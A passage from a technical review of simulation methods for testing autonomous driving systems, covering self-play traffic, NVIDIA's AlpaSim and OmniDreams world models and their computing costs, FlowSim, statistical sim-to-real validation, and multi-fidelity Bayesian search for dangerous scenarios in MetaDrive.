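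Tyre limits are also missing. Gigaflow caps sideways acceleration at 4 metres per second squared and braking at 5, so its cars never come close to skidding on a dry road. PufferDrive originally had no friction limit, and Sisask and colleagues saw cars take sharp bends at impossible speeds. They added a limit that makes a car run wide if it enters a bend too fast. Their friction values range from 0.7 to 1.3, which does not cover ice.

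### Whether self-play traffic behaves like human traffic

Self-play rewards policies for avoiding collisions with copies of themselves, which they can do with habits that no human driver shares. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. A car that does well when tested in self-play traffic may also have adapted to those habits rather than to how people drive.

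Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had to give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. When the researchers hid the line that marks who has to yield, the outcome changed in only one case. The policy had learned to negotiate these encounters without learning the right-of-way rule. A car tested in such traffic could pull out in front of vehicles with priority and still avoid a collision.

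The policy also behaved inconsistently towards pedestrians. It stopped for 39 percent of those waiting at a crossing and drove across in front of 15 percent of those already walking. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, so this result is partly due to the training set-up.

Gigaflow uses a more elaborate reward and varies its weights, so some drivers are cautious and others run red lights. Up to 5 percent of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake without warning. This exposes a tested car to more hazards, but the researchers chose these percentages to train a defensive driver, not to reproduce how often people make mistakes.

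Waymo's simulation benchmark scores how closely simulated movements match recorded ones. The recorded drives themselves scored 0.72, and simulated road users that never move scored 0.50. Gigaflow's policy, which did not train on human driving, scored 0.62, about halfway between the two. The best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.66.

A little human data helps considerably. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers. They then ran self-play in PufferDrive with a penalty for departing from that network's choices. For the test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths:

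| | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data | With 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Collisions were also less severe with human data. Only 2 percent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent for the policy trained by pure self-play. The self-play policy also finished scenes faster, in 38 time steps on average instead of 64. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, so the comparison does not show how much human data would improve a policy trained with Gigaflow's longer list of rewards.

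Cornelisse and colleagues also found that a model can drive like people without driving safely. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had a higher realism score than their policy, 0.755 against 0.725, but caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes. A developer therefore has to check simulated traffic for both realism and safety. The replay test is also limited because recorded drivers cannot react. It shows whether the policy fits in with what people did, but not how they would have responded to it.

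### Moving policies to other simulators and real data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one Gigaflow policy, without further training, on three benchmarks with different maps and traffic, where a policy that had only learned the quirks of its simulator should do badly. The Gigaflow policy beat the previous best result on all three. On nuPlan, which uses scenes from recorded drives in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. On Longest6, a set of long routes in CARLA, it scored 92, against 83 for a hand-designed driver.

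In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, the scene started with a collision or a simulated car swerved into the policy's path. Benchmark failures are therefore a poor measure of driving errors, although the researchers were judging their own policy.

The benchmarks are not fully independent tests of Gigaflow. Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps, so CARLA's roads were not entirely new to it. In nuPlan and Waymax, the roads and starting positions come from real recordings, which include some perception errors, but a simple formula controls how the other cars keep their distance. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow's synthetic maps and the uniform dynamics of its road users. Gigaflow varies their size and response to steering and throttle,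 but all of them, including pedestrians, move according to the bicycle model.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system, but their policies performed worse. They scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, they collided in 2.2 and 4.3 percent of scenes, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow. These results do not refute Gigaflow's, because the networks were a tenth the size, had far less driving experience and had not been trained on CARLA maps. They do show that self-play alone does not guarantee a policy that works in other simulators.

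Several failures came from differences between the simulators. In CARLA, the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress until the researchers randomly varied the response to steering and acceleration during training. Of 110 red-light violations, about 84 percent arose because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red, whereas the training simulator does not. In the remaining 16 percent, the policy had learned to drive around the stop line, which covered only its own lane, by using the oncoming lane. The training simulator had not recorded this manoeuvre as a violation.

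Driving policies trained on crude images may transfer to new roads better than those trained on exact measurements. Yin and colleagues moved their policies from CARLA maps to road layouts from the Waymo dataset. The image-trained policy reached 86 percent of its goals, compared with 72 percent for the policy given full object lists, and collided less than half as often. On the original maps, the image-trained policy had collided more often than the other and run more red lights, probably because a distant traffic light fills only a few pixels. The researchers attribute the reversal to Pictura's drawings, which look much the same for both sets of roads, while lane spacing and other measurements differ. All the cars ran the same policy, so the test shows transfer to real road layouts but not to human traffic.

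There is still no evidence from real roads for these policies. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, where their policy drove 3 million kilometres between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but every simulated car around the policy was a carefully driving copy of the same policy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that its policies also drive robustly from real-world observations after light adaptation of their perception component. Sisask and colleagues want to put their policy on the road in Tartu, but they consider its collision rate too high and still have to train it with hidden objects and faulty detections.

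## NVIDIA AlpaSim and OmniDreams, which generate camera images

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, supplies photorealistic camera images, so engineers can test a driving system from camera input to planned path. GPUDrive and Gigaflow cannot run systems that need camera images. NVIDIA often uses AlpaSim to test Alpamayo, a neural network with 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo takes video from up to four cameras, writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre, such as moving left to avoid traffic cones, and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

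### One AlpaSim step

AlpaSim runs the usual closed loop, in which the driving policy returns a planned path, AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users, and a separate program produces new camera frames for the policy. That program can be NuRec, which rebuilds recorded scenes, or OmniDreams, which generates video. OmniDreams produces frames in batches, 16 at a time for four cameras. At 30 frames per second, a batch lasts 533 milliseconds. OmniDreams needs every road user's position in all 16 frames before it can draw them, so AlpaSim fixes all the paths until the next batch starts. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7.4 metres during a batch and cannot change course. If a pedestrian steps out early in a batch, the car may hit them only because the simulator delayed the car's reaction. NVIDIA hopes to shorten the batches, eventually to single frames.

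A simulator that generates photorealistic images can still have very simple traffic. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a driving system they entered in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. The other road users in the challenge repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

### Rebuilt scenes and invented scenes

NuRec uses *neural reconstruction* to turn a recorded drive into a 3D scene, from which it can render new camera views. It builds the scene from a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. NVIDIA released AlpaSim with about 900 of these scenes, each 20 seconds long, or five hours of driving.

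The images are most accurate near the recorded route. If the car under test swerves, the simulator must render views that no camera recorded, and the images may contain blur, ghosting, holes or floating fragments. Walking pedestrians are also difficult to render because their limbs move while the cameras record them.

OmniDreams is a *world model*, a generative AI model that produces the next sensor images from past images and the vehicle's actions. NVIDIA presented it in June 2026 and has since renamed it Cosmos-Dreams, according to Pal (2026), in *Patronus*. It was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. For each test, it needs a first image, a text description of the weather and light, and a simple drawing of the scene from each camera's viewpoint, with lanes as lines and road users as boxes. AlpaSim determines where things are by updating the drawing as the car moves,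 and OmniDreams fills in their appearance. An engineer can turn a sunny junction into a snowy one by changing the text, or add a cyclist by adding a box.

Unusual objects are harder to add. An engineer can paint an animal into the first image, but if the drawing has no box for it, the two inputs conflict. NVIDIA trained a variant of OmniDreams with some boxes missing so that it would keep such objects in the video and move them plausibly. Because the animal then exists only in the images, a collision check that uses AlpaSim's boxes would not detect the car driving through it.

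The two methods also work together. NVIDIA trained another version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images while preserving the layout of the scene. *Controllable Surround-View Video World Model for Long-Horizon Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does the same with BoschDreams, Bosch's seven-camera model. Its repairs reduced the statistical difference between rendered and real images by about 30 percent. NVIDIA also offers a tool that fills in the missing sides of objects that the cameras saw from only one side.

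### Why more cameras and a longer history cost more

OmniDreams has to keep its images consistent: a lorry that leaves the front camera's view should look the same when it appears in the side camera's. It does this through *attention*, an operation that compares parts of images with one another. With N cameras and T time steps, there are N × T images. Comparing all of them with one another takes this many image pairs:

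(N × T)² = N²T²

NVIDIA splits the operation in two. Each camera's images are compared over time, which takes T² pairs per camera, and images from different cameras are compared only within the same time step, which takes N² pairs. NVIDIA gives the cost as:

NT² + N²

The N² term covers a single time step, so the total for all T steps is NT² + N²T. With four cameras and eight time steps, full attention needs 1,024 pairs and the split version needs 384. With seven cameras, the numbers are 3,136 and 840. Higher resolution increases the computation for every pair, because each image has more parts to compare.

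The history would also grow with every second of driving, so OmniDreams keeps only the most recent part. The four-camera version uses information from the last 32 video frames, or about 1.1 seconds, and from the first image. The computation per frame stays the same however long the drive lasts. But if a van disappears behind a lorry for three seconds, only its box is certain to be kept, so the van may reappear in a different colour.

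BoschDreams saves more computation by comparing each camera only with its neighbours, which keeps 14 of the 42 links between different cameras. It produces 10.85 frames per second for each of seven cameras, at a lower resolution than OmniDreams.

### The price of an hour of images

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* gives speeds for 720p images on GB300 data-centre processors. The frame rates are per camera, so 105 frames per second with four cameras means 420 images per second. At 30 frames per second of simulated time, the price is:

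GPU-hours per simulated hour = number of processors × 30 / frames per second per camera

| Cameras | Processors | Frames per second per camera | GPU-hours per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 68 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 8 | 103 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 48 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 74 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 105 | 4.6 |

The fastest set-up is also the most expensive per simulated hour, because processors that share a task spend part of their time waiting and exchanging data. A developer with thousands of tests to run would do better to give each test one or four processors.

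The actual computing time may be higher, because NVIDIA's timings exclude the work of updating the stored history, which runs in the background. With four cameras on one processor, the update takes 558 milliseconds per batch, in addition to the 1,289 milliseconds for the images. If the processor serves several tests and is never idle, the update and the image generation have to share its time, and the total could approach 3.5 GPU-hours.

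At 2.5 GPU-hours, simulating the 275 million miles from Kalra and Paddock's calculation would take 27.5 million GPU-hours, or about three years on 1,000 processors. Gigaflow would take 61 hours on eight processors. NVIDIA acknowledges that OmniDreams needs much more computation than reconstruction does.

### The driving system's share of the bill

The policy also has to process the images. Alpamayo 1.5 took 717 milliseconds per decision on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation processor. At ten decisions per simulated second, that comes to 7.2 GPU-hours per simulated hour, which is more than OmniDreams uses to generate the images, although OmniDreams ran on a different processor. At one decision per batch of images, it comes to 1.3 GPU-hours per simulated hour.

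*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduced Alpamayo's time per decision to 151 milliseconds. Alpamayo uses the last four images from each camera, but it has already processed three of them for the previous decision, so FlashDrive processes only the new one. A small additional network drafts several words of the explanation at once, and the large network checks them. FlashDrive also skips half of the steps that refine the path and uses less precise numbers in part of the network.

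When researchers changed only the policy, AlpaSim's average time for a complete step fell from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds on 100 recorded scenes. The original policy must therefore have taken at least 687 milliseconds, or 60 percent of the step. A faster image generator could not have saved that time. AlpaSim can run the policy for one scene while it renders another, which keeps the processors busy but does not reduce the total computation.

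FlashDrive also changed how the car drove. The collision rate fell from 19 to 15 percent and the share of drives that left the road fell from 41 to 32 percent, while wrong-lane driving rose from 45 to 51 percent. With 100 scenes, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer who speeds up the policy only for testing is testing different software from what will drive the car.

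Using a smaller policy saves even more computing time. Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and came third in NVIDIA's challenge. Their policy takes 42 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Alpamayo 1.5 takes almost 1,900 milliseconds per frame on the same card.

### How realistic OmniDreams' images are

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams' output with real video on 1,000 scenes kept out of training. The main measure, Fréchet video distance (FVD), uses a neural network to extract features from both sets of videos and compares their statistics. Lower scores are better. The final single-camera model scored 24.8, slightly better than the 26.8 scored by the much slower model NVIDIA derived it from.

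That score comes from a slower version of OmniDreams. To reach its top speeds, OmniDreams uses a simpler decoder, the component that turns the network's output into pixels, and this raised the FVD to 45.4. The change had less effect on software that looks for vehicles and lane markings in the images. Its vehicle-detection score fell from 0.400 to 0.376 and its lane score from 0.828 to 0.813. For a test of perception, these smaller losses probably matter more than the general look of the video. NVIDIA's comparison does not include the same software's scores on real video, so it is unclear how much generated images lower these scores even with the original decoder.

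Image quality also declines during a drive, because OmniDreams builds each batch on its own earlier output and errors accumulate. NVIDIA divided 20-second videos into four parts and compared each with real video:

| Training method | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 109 | 183 | 258 | 409 |
| With longer example videos | 96 | 151 | 203 | 268 |

Even with the better method, the FVD almost triples within 20 seconds. NVIDIA describes the quality after several minutes as decent, but gives no measurements for drives of that length. A failure late in a simulated drive is therefore weaker evidence against the policy than one in the first few seconds.

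To find out whether the images affect test results, NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 scenes, once with NuRec and once with OmniDreams. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by their total number of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, but the evidence is weaker than that. Three of the four policies were the same Alpamayo model with four, two and one cameras, and almost any usable simulator should rank those three correctly. The fourth was built from OmniDreams. NVIDIA also compared OmniDreams with NuRec instead of real driving, on the grounds that NuRec is accurate near the recorded route, and counted only incidents within 4 metres of that route.

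NVIDIA used both simulators to render each path that the policies had driven, then sorted the videos by distance from the recorded route. Close to the route, NuRec and OmniDreams were about equally realistic. NuRec's images quickly got worse with distance, while those from OmniDreams changed much less. This gives OmniDreams an advantage in tests where the car makes a mistake and leaves the recorded path. But a realistic image can still be wrong. If no camera recorded what was behind a parked van, NuRec may show a visible hole, while OmniDreams fills the gap with something plausible that an engineer has no reason to question.

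### Comparisons with real drives

The most direct test is to have the same system drive the same road in reality and in simulation. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) did this on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat using its front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 kilometres per hour. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and tested the network both with CARLA's ordinary graphics and with images made by Gaussian splatting, the technique behind NuRec.

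| | Real street | Gaussian splatting | CARLA graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |

With CARLA's graphics, the network left the road twice and crashed into a car once, on a street it could drive without trouble. A developer who relied on these images would have looked for a fault that did not exist. Gaussian splatting gave the right overall result, but the car did not follow the same path as in reality. It steered more smoothly than the real car and was outside the expected driving corridor 67 percent of the time, by about half a metre on average. That can be enough to make a car touch a parked vehicle's mirror. The experiment covers one street, one simple driving system and no moving traffic.

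For AlpaSim itself, the evidence comes from a statistical method. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a small number of real drives with many simulated ones to estimate how well a car performs on average. They first simulate each real drive and measure how closely the two results are related. They then use additional simulated drives to make the real-world estimate more precise. With n real drives, k additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ between the paired results, the uncertainty shrinks as follows:

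variance with simulation / variance without = 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

The method depends on drives that go badly on the road also going badly in the simulator. The simulator does not have to be exact. If it always makes the car stop a metre too late, the error cancels out, because the method compares each real drive with its own simulation.

The formula also shows when a precise simulator is worth the extra computing. Suppose a developer has 100 real drives. With a correlation of 0.9, adding 900 simulated drives reduces the variance by 73 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the same number reduces it by only 22 percent, and further runs would add little because the reduction can never exceed 25 percent.

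NVIDIA reports that AlpaSim reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83 percent. In this best case, the formula requires a correlation of at least 0.91, and a developer would need only about a sixth as many real drives for the same precision. The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues point out that rare, severe outcomes and known types of failure need separate tests.

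Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving vehicles, also compares real and simulated drives. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company starts its simulator, Waabi World, from one moment in a truck's recorded drive and measures how far the virtual truck then departs from the real one. Waabi gives the simulator an average realism score of 99.7 percent.

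The company designed both the simulator and the score. The score is also an average, which can hide the cases that matter most. A truck on a motorway mostly keeps its lane and speed, which is easy to reproduce, so the score could stay high even if the simulator were wrong in most emergencies. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objected more generally to training and testing AI in worlds made by AI: "Where's the ground truth?" A scene copied from a recording can be checked against that recording, but there is no ground truth for a scene that a world model has invented, and rare, invented scenes are the main reason to use a world model.

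### FlowSim, which skips the images

A developer could try to do without camera images if they take a lot of computing to generate and are never quite right. FlowSim, which researchers at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published in October 2026, instead predicts the driving network's internal representation of the scene. It starts from the representation of a recorded moment and adds the map, the car's own movement and the new positions of road users.

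Wu and colleagues tested whether UniAD, an end-to-end driving system, plans the same path from simulated images as from real ones. They measured the average distance between the two planned paths. The simulated images came from FlowSim, from a reconstruction method called SplatAD and from a world model called DreamForge. The test used 3,858 moments from 150 recorded scenes.

| Method | Path difference after 0.5 s | Path difference after 4 s | Computing time |
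|---|---|---|---|
| FlowSim | 0.53 m | 0.66 m | 0.04 s |
| SplatAD | 0.31 m | 0.61 m | 0.13 s |
| DreamForge | 0.30 m | 0.99 m | 92 to 726 s |

After half a second, when UniAD could still use real images of the preceding moments, the image-based methods, SplatAD and DreamForge, both did better than FlowSim. After four seconds, when UniAD had to rely on simulated images, FlowSim clearly beat DreamForge and nearly matched SplatAD. FlowSim best preserved where UniAD located other road users, with an average error of 2.2 metres, compared with 4.7 for SplatAD and 6.2 for DreamForge. With a second driving system, TransFuser, FlowSim's planned paths differed by 0.38 metres after half a second and took 0.06 seconds to compute. The figures for OmniRe, another reconstruction method, were 0.61 metres and 0.45 seconds.

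DreamForge's computing time is not representative of current world models. It needed 92 seconds to simulate half a second on an A100, an older data-centre processor, while OmniDreams generates 0.53 seconds of four-camera video in 1.3 seconds on one GB300. FlowSim still needs far less computing time, but by a factor of tens rather than thousands.

Wu and colleagues conclude that closed-loop tests do not need images, but their measurements are not closed-loop. FlowSim received the recorded positions of the car and other road users, so the planned path had no effect on what came next. The only closed-loop drive they show lasts 5.5 seconds. In it, a car that stopped at a red light in the recording keeps going. FlowSim's output remained plausible, but there was no real drive to compare it with.

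FlowSim also cannot introduce a new perception problem. Its inputs describe positions, roads and movement, so they can represent low sun, a dirty lens or an unusual paint colour only if that condition was already present in the recorded moment from which the prediction starts. If an engineer adds a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, FlowSim receives the same box as it would for a pedestrian in a yellow jacket at noon.

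FlowSim learns from the network's response to real images, including its errors, so if the network regularly misplaces distant cyclists, FlowSim's predictions should too. Occasional errors, such as missing a pedestrian in one frame out of fifty, are more likely to disappear. The version for UniAD learns to keep its average error small, which favours the network's typical response.

Image-based simulators can reveal new perception failures, but they also produce false ones, as CARLA's graphics did in Munich. A failure on generated images is a reason to look for similar real images or to stage the scene on a test track. FlowSim is suited instead to checking how the planning part of a network responds to many arrangements of traffic while the perception part stays the same. When engineers change the perception part, they have to retrain FlowSim on the updated network's responses to real recordings.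 Running the network on those recordings also tests its perception without a simulator.

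## The MetaDrive experiment on lowering the frame rate

A developer can reduce the computation a simulation needs by updating the simulated world less often, without replacing any part of the simulator. At 60 updates per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 23 centimetres between updates. At 10 updates per second, it moves 1.4 metres, and the simulator does about a sixth of the computation. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) tried a method called MFBO-Drive, which chooses the update rate separately for each scenario during a search for dangerous ones.

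The experiment used MetaDrive, the lightweight simulator whose scenarios take 461 numbers to describe. The numbers fix five connected stretches of road, such as a curve or a roundabout, the ego vehicle's start and destination, and the starting positions, sizes and other properties of up to 40 other vehicles. The driving system is a small neural network that comes with MetaDrive and steers by simulated distance readings. Each run produces a driving score:

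driving score = share of route completed × share of time in the correct lane × 0.65^(collisions with pavements) × 0.60^(collisions with vehicles)

A perfect drive scores 1. A car that completes 80 percent of its route, keeps to its lane 90 percent of the time and hits one vehicle scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43. The search looks for the scenario with the lowest score.

MFBO-Drive can run a scenario at 10, 20, 30 or 60 updates per second. The computation MetaDrive needs grows in proportion to the rate, so the researchers counted runs at these rates as 1, 2, 3 and 6 units.

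### How Bayesian optimization picks the next test

Random search runs scenarios drawn at random and keeps the worst one. *Bayesian optimization* uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. It needs a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model that predicts the result of a simulation without running it and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After every run, the program refits the surrogate with the new result included and uses it to compare the remaining scenarios.

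If the program always ran the scenario with the worst predicted score, it might keep testing variations of the first crash it found. If it always ran the most uncertain scenario, it would spend much of its budget on harmless traffic. MFBO-Drive gives both considerations equal weight. With danger defined as 1 minus the driving score, it picks the scenario with the highest value of:

predicted danger + uncertainty

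The surrogate is a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees. Each tree predicts a scenario's score from a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that describe it. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the results. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. A large standard deviation means the program has too few results to predict the score reliably.

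Most Bayesian optimization uses a Gaussian process, a model based on the assumption that similar inputs give similar results. It works best with fewer than 20 input variables. On these scenarios, each described by 461 numbers, its predictions were far worse than using the average score every time. The random forest reached an R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

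That 0.83 is probably too favourable. The data came from 1,000 scenarios, each run at all four rates. The researchers split the 4,000 results at random into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth. For about 99.9 percent of the test results, the training data therefore included the same scenario at another rate, usually with nearly the same score. During a search, the forest has to predict results for scenarios that are not in its training data, and that data contains at most a few hundred results.

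### One step with the update rate included

In the multi-fidelity version, the update rate is an additional input to the surrogate, so the program can predict a scenario's score at every rate. It first picks the most promising scenario as judged at 60 updates per second. Suppose three candidates remain, with invented numbers:

| Scenario | Predicted danger at 60 updates per second | Uncertainty | Sum |
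|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The program picks B, although A has the higher predicted danger. It then looks for the lowest rate at which the prediction for B stays close to the full-rate prediction of 0.40. Say the surrogate predicts 0.28 at 10 updates per second, 0.37 at 20 and 0.39 at 30. The differences are 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.05, the program runs B at 20 updates per second and uses 2 units instead of 6.

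One time in ten, the program runs the scenario at full rate regardless of this calculation, which raises the average computation for a step like this one to 2.4 units. Osikowicz and colleagues added the rule because standard multi-fidelity optimization used too many low-rate runs early on. With few full-rate results to correct it, the surrogate steered the search towards misleading scenarios.

If B is more dangerous than predicted, the refitted surrogate will predict more danger in similar scenarios, and the program may run one of those next. The program removes B from the pool, so it never reruns B at a higher frame rate.

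### What the cheaper runs gained

The experiment compared MFBO-Drive with random search and ordinary Bayesian optimization, both of which ran only at 60 updates per second. Each search was limited to 600 units of computation, enough for 100 full-rate runs, and used the first 60 units on random scenarios. The researchers had already run a pool of 100,000 scenarios at full rate, so they could measure how far the worst driving score a search had found so far was from the worst in the pool. They repeated each search 50 times.

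Averaged over the whole budget, this gap was 36.7 percent smaller for MFBO-Drive than for random search and 16.8 percent smaller than for ordinary Bayesian optimization. Osikowicz and colleagues call this an improvement in cost-effectiveness. It does not mean that a developer needs 16.8 percent fewer runs, and the lead over ordinary Bayesian optimization did not last. The table shows how often a randomly chosen MFBO-Drive search was ahead of a randomly chosen competitor, with ties counted as half:

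| Units spent | Ahead of random search | Ahead of ordinary Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 68% |
| 200 | 70% | 60% |
| 300 | 72% | 53% |
| 400 | 67% | 49% |
| 500 | 66% | 48% |
| 600 | 69% | 48% |

The method's lead over ordinary Bayesian optimization is statistically significant only at 100 units. The method therefore helps a developer who can run the equivalent of 15 to 30 full-rate simulations, but makes little difference to one who can run 100.

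Some of MFBO-Drive's early lead comes from running more scenarios during the random phase, not from choosing them better. In that phase it also picks its update rates at random, so a scenario uses 3 units on average and 60 units cover about 20 scenarios, compared with 10 for the full-rate searches.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, an ordinary Bayesian search that always uses a low rate. At 10 updates per second, such a search could run 600 scenarios on the same budget. The experiment therefore shows that low-rate runs help early in a search, but not that choosing the rate for each scenario works better than lowering it for all of them. The forced full-rate runs also have no clear benefit. Without them, the average gap was 8.4 percent smaller, a difference that may be due to chance. The researchers still recommend these runs because some searches became unstable without them.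 Forcing half of all runs to full rate made the average gap 22 percent larger.

The researchers could look up the full-rate score of any scenario in the pool, but a developer who finds a crash at 10 updates per second has to confirm it by running the scenario again at 60. Each confirmation uses 6 units of computing, so confirming the 20 worst scenarios uses 120, a fifth of the budget.

The savings would also be smaller in a simulator that takes a long time to start. If loading a map takes a minute and the full-rate drive takes another, lowering the frame rate from 60 to 10 shortens the test from 120 seconds to 70, a saving of 42 percent instead of 83. Osikowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their cost units leave out such fixed delays. They have not yet tried the method on a slower simulator. They estimate that the same evaluation on one would take 160 days of computing at a minute per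 run.

### Whether a lower rate changes the result

The method depends on low-rate runs giving nearly the same scores as full-rate ones. The researchers ran 1,000 scenarios at all four rates, and the driving score changed by less than 0.05 in 92.5 percent of them. They conclude that changes in fidelity do not affect these scenarios, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports.

The MetaDrive experiment compared each rate only with the next higher one: 10 with 20, 20 with 30, and 30 with 60. A score that fell by 0.04 at each step would pass all three comparisons but differ by 0.12 between 10 and 60 updates per second. The search relies on the difference from the full rate, which the paper does not report.

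The driving score also hides changes in the most dangerous scenarios. Each additional collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 percent, which takes 0.4 off a perfect score but only 0.04 off a score of 0.1, too little to count as a change. Below a score of 0.125, a lower update rate can therefore add or remove a crash without making the scenario "sensitive". This matters because the search is meant to find scenarios with very low scores.

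Other evidence also suggests that averages over random scenarios may be too reassuring. Sorokin and colleagues compared different simulators, rather than different update rates within one simulator, and found that the disagreements were concentrated in safety-critical situations. If changing the update rate has a similar effect, a search for critical scenarios will produce unreliable low-rate results more than 7.5 percent of the time.

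Osikowicz and colleagues looked for a feature that the sensitive scenarios shared, such as a particular road shape, and found none. An engineer therefore cannot write a simple rule, such as running every roundabout at full rate. They see this as a reason to use a surrogate to find the pattern. But the surrogate has to learn it from a few hundred runs, and the researchers do not report how often it chose a rate that was too low.

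The effect of a lower frame rate also depends on the driving system. MetaDrive's small network bases its decisions on distance readings, whereas a full driving system also tracks objects from one image to the next and estimates their speed from the change in position. Longer gaps between images could affect that tracking even if they don't change how the small network drives. MetaDrive's scenarios also contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so the 92.5 percent figure doesn't cover cases such as a child running into the road between two updates.

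### When the same test gives different results

A changed result can be attributed to the update rate only if the scenario gives the same result when rerun at the same rate. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 9,729 scenarios twice at full rate. Although they fixed the random seeds and restarted the simulator after every run, 1.52 percent of the scenarios, about 148, had different scores the second time. That count includes differences as small as the fifth significant digit, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 7.5 percent of scenarios that were sensitive to the rate.

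Other simulators can be much less consistent. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive and CARLA, at 20 updates per second in both. They called a scenario flaky if the number of collisions or other violations varied between runs:

| | MetaDrive | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,000 | 220 |
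| Flaky scenarios | 3 | 96 |
| Share | 0.3% | 43.6% |

The two simulators ran different scenarios and different driving systems, so the gap does not come from the simulators alone. Of the 96 flaky CARLA scenarios, 46 had three or more different outcomes. In one of these, a car in the next lane sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, which caused a severe crash and ended the test. In other runs the car stayed behind the ego vehicle, the collision was milder, and the ego vehicle finished the route.

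In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, so the cause is probably how CARLA sets up a scenario. Making the simulator wait for the test program at every step does not guarantee repeatable results. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also found that inconsistent results were common across two simulators and five test set-ups.

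With this much variation, an engineer who sees a crash at 10 updates per second and none at 60 cannot tell from two runs whether the rate caused the difference. The lower rate makes it easier to repeat the test, because ten runs at 10 updates per second take less computation than two at 60. Repeats average out random variation, but they do not correct an error that the low rate causes every time.

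### Earlier methods that combine cheap and expensive tests

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches*, proposed combining road tests, track tests, simulations and results from older software in one statistical model. They rank these sources by how far they trust them, fit a Gaussian process to the least trusted one, and then fit another to the difference between each source and the next:

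predicted road result = result from the cheapest source + predicted differences up to the road test

MFBO-Drive first chooses a scenario, then looks for the acceptable way to run it that uses the least computation. It does not calculate which test is expected to give the most information per unit of computation.

In a lane-change example, adding 1,000 less accurate results to 500 accurate ones reduced the squared prediction error by 30 percent. However, Huang and colleagues made the less accurate results by adding random noise to accurate ones, and such noise averages out over many tests. A simulator with the wrong tyre friction or too few updates is wrong in the same direction every time, and the example does not test that kind of error.

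*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses low-fidelity simulations, which need less computing, to find a crash and then adapts it to a high-fidelity one. In adaptive stress testing, a neural network controls the hazards, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's measurements. Training rewards the network for causing a collision through the most likely behaviour it can find. To transfer a crash, the program starts the high-fidelity simulation a few steps before the collision and trains the network until the car crashes there too. It then moves the starting point further back until it can produce the whole sequence. If this fails repeatedly, the program discards the crash as a product of the low-fidelity simulator.

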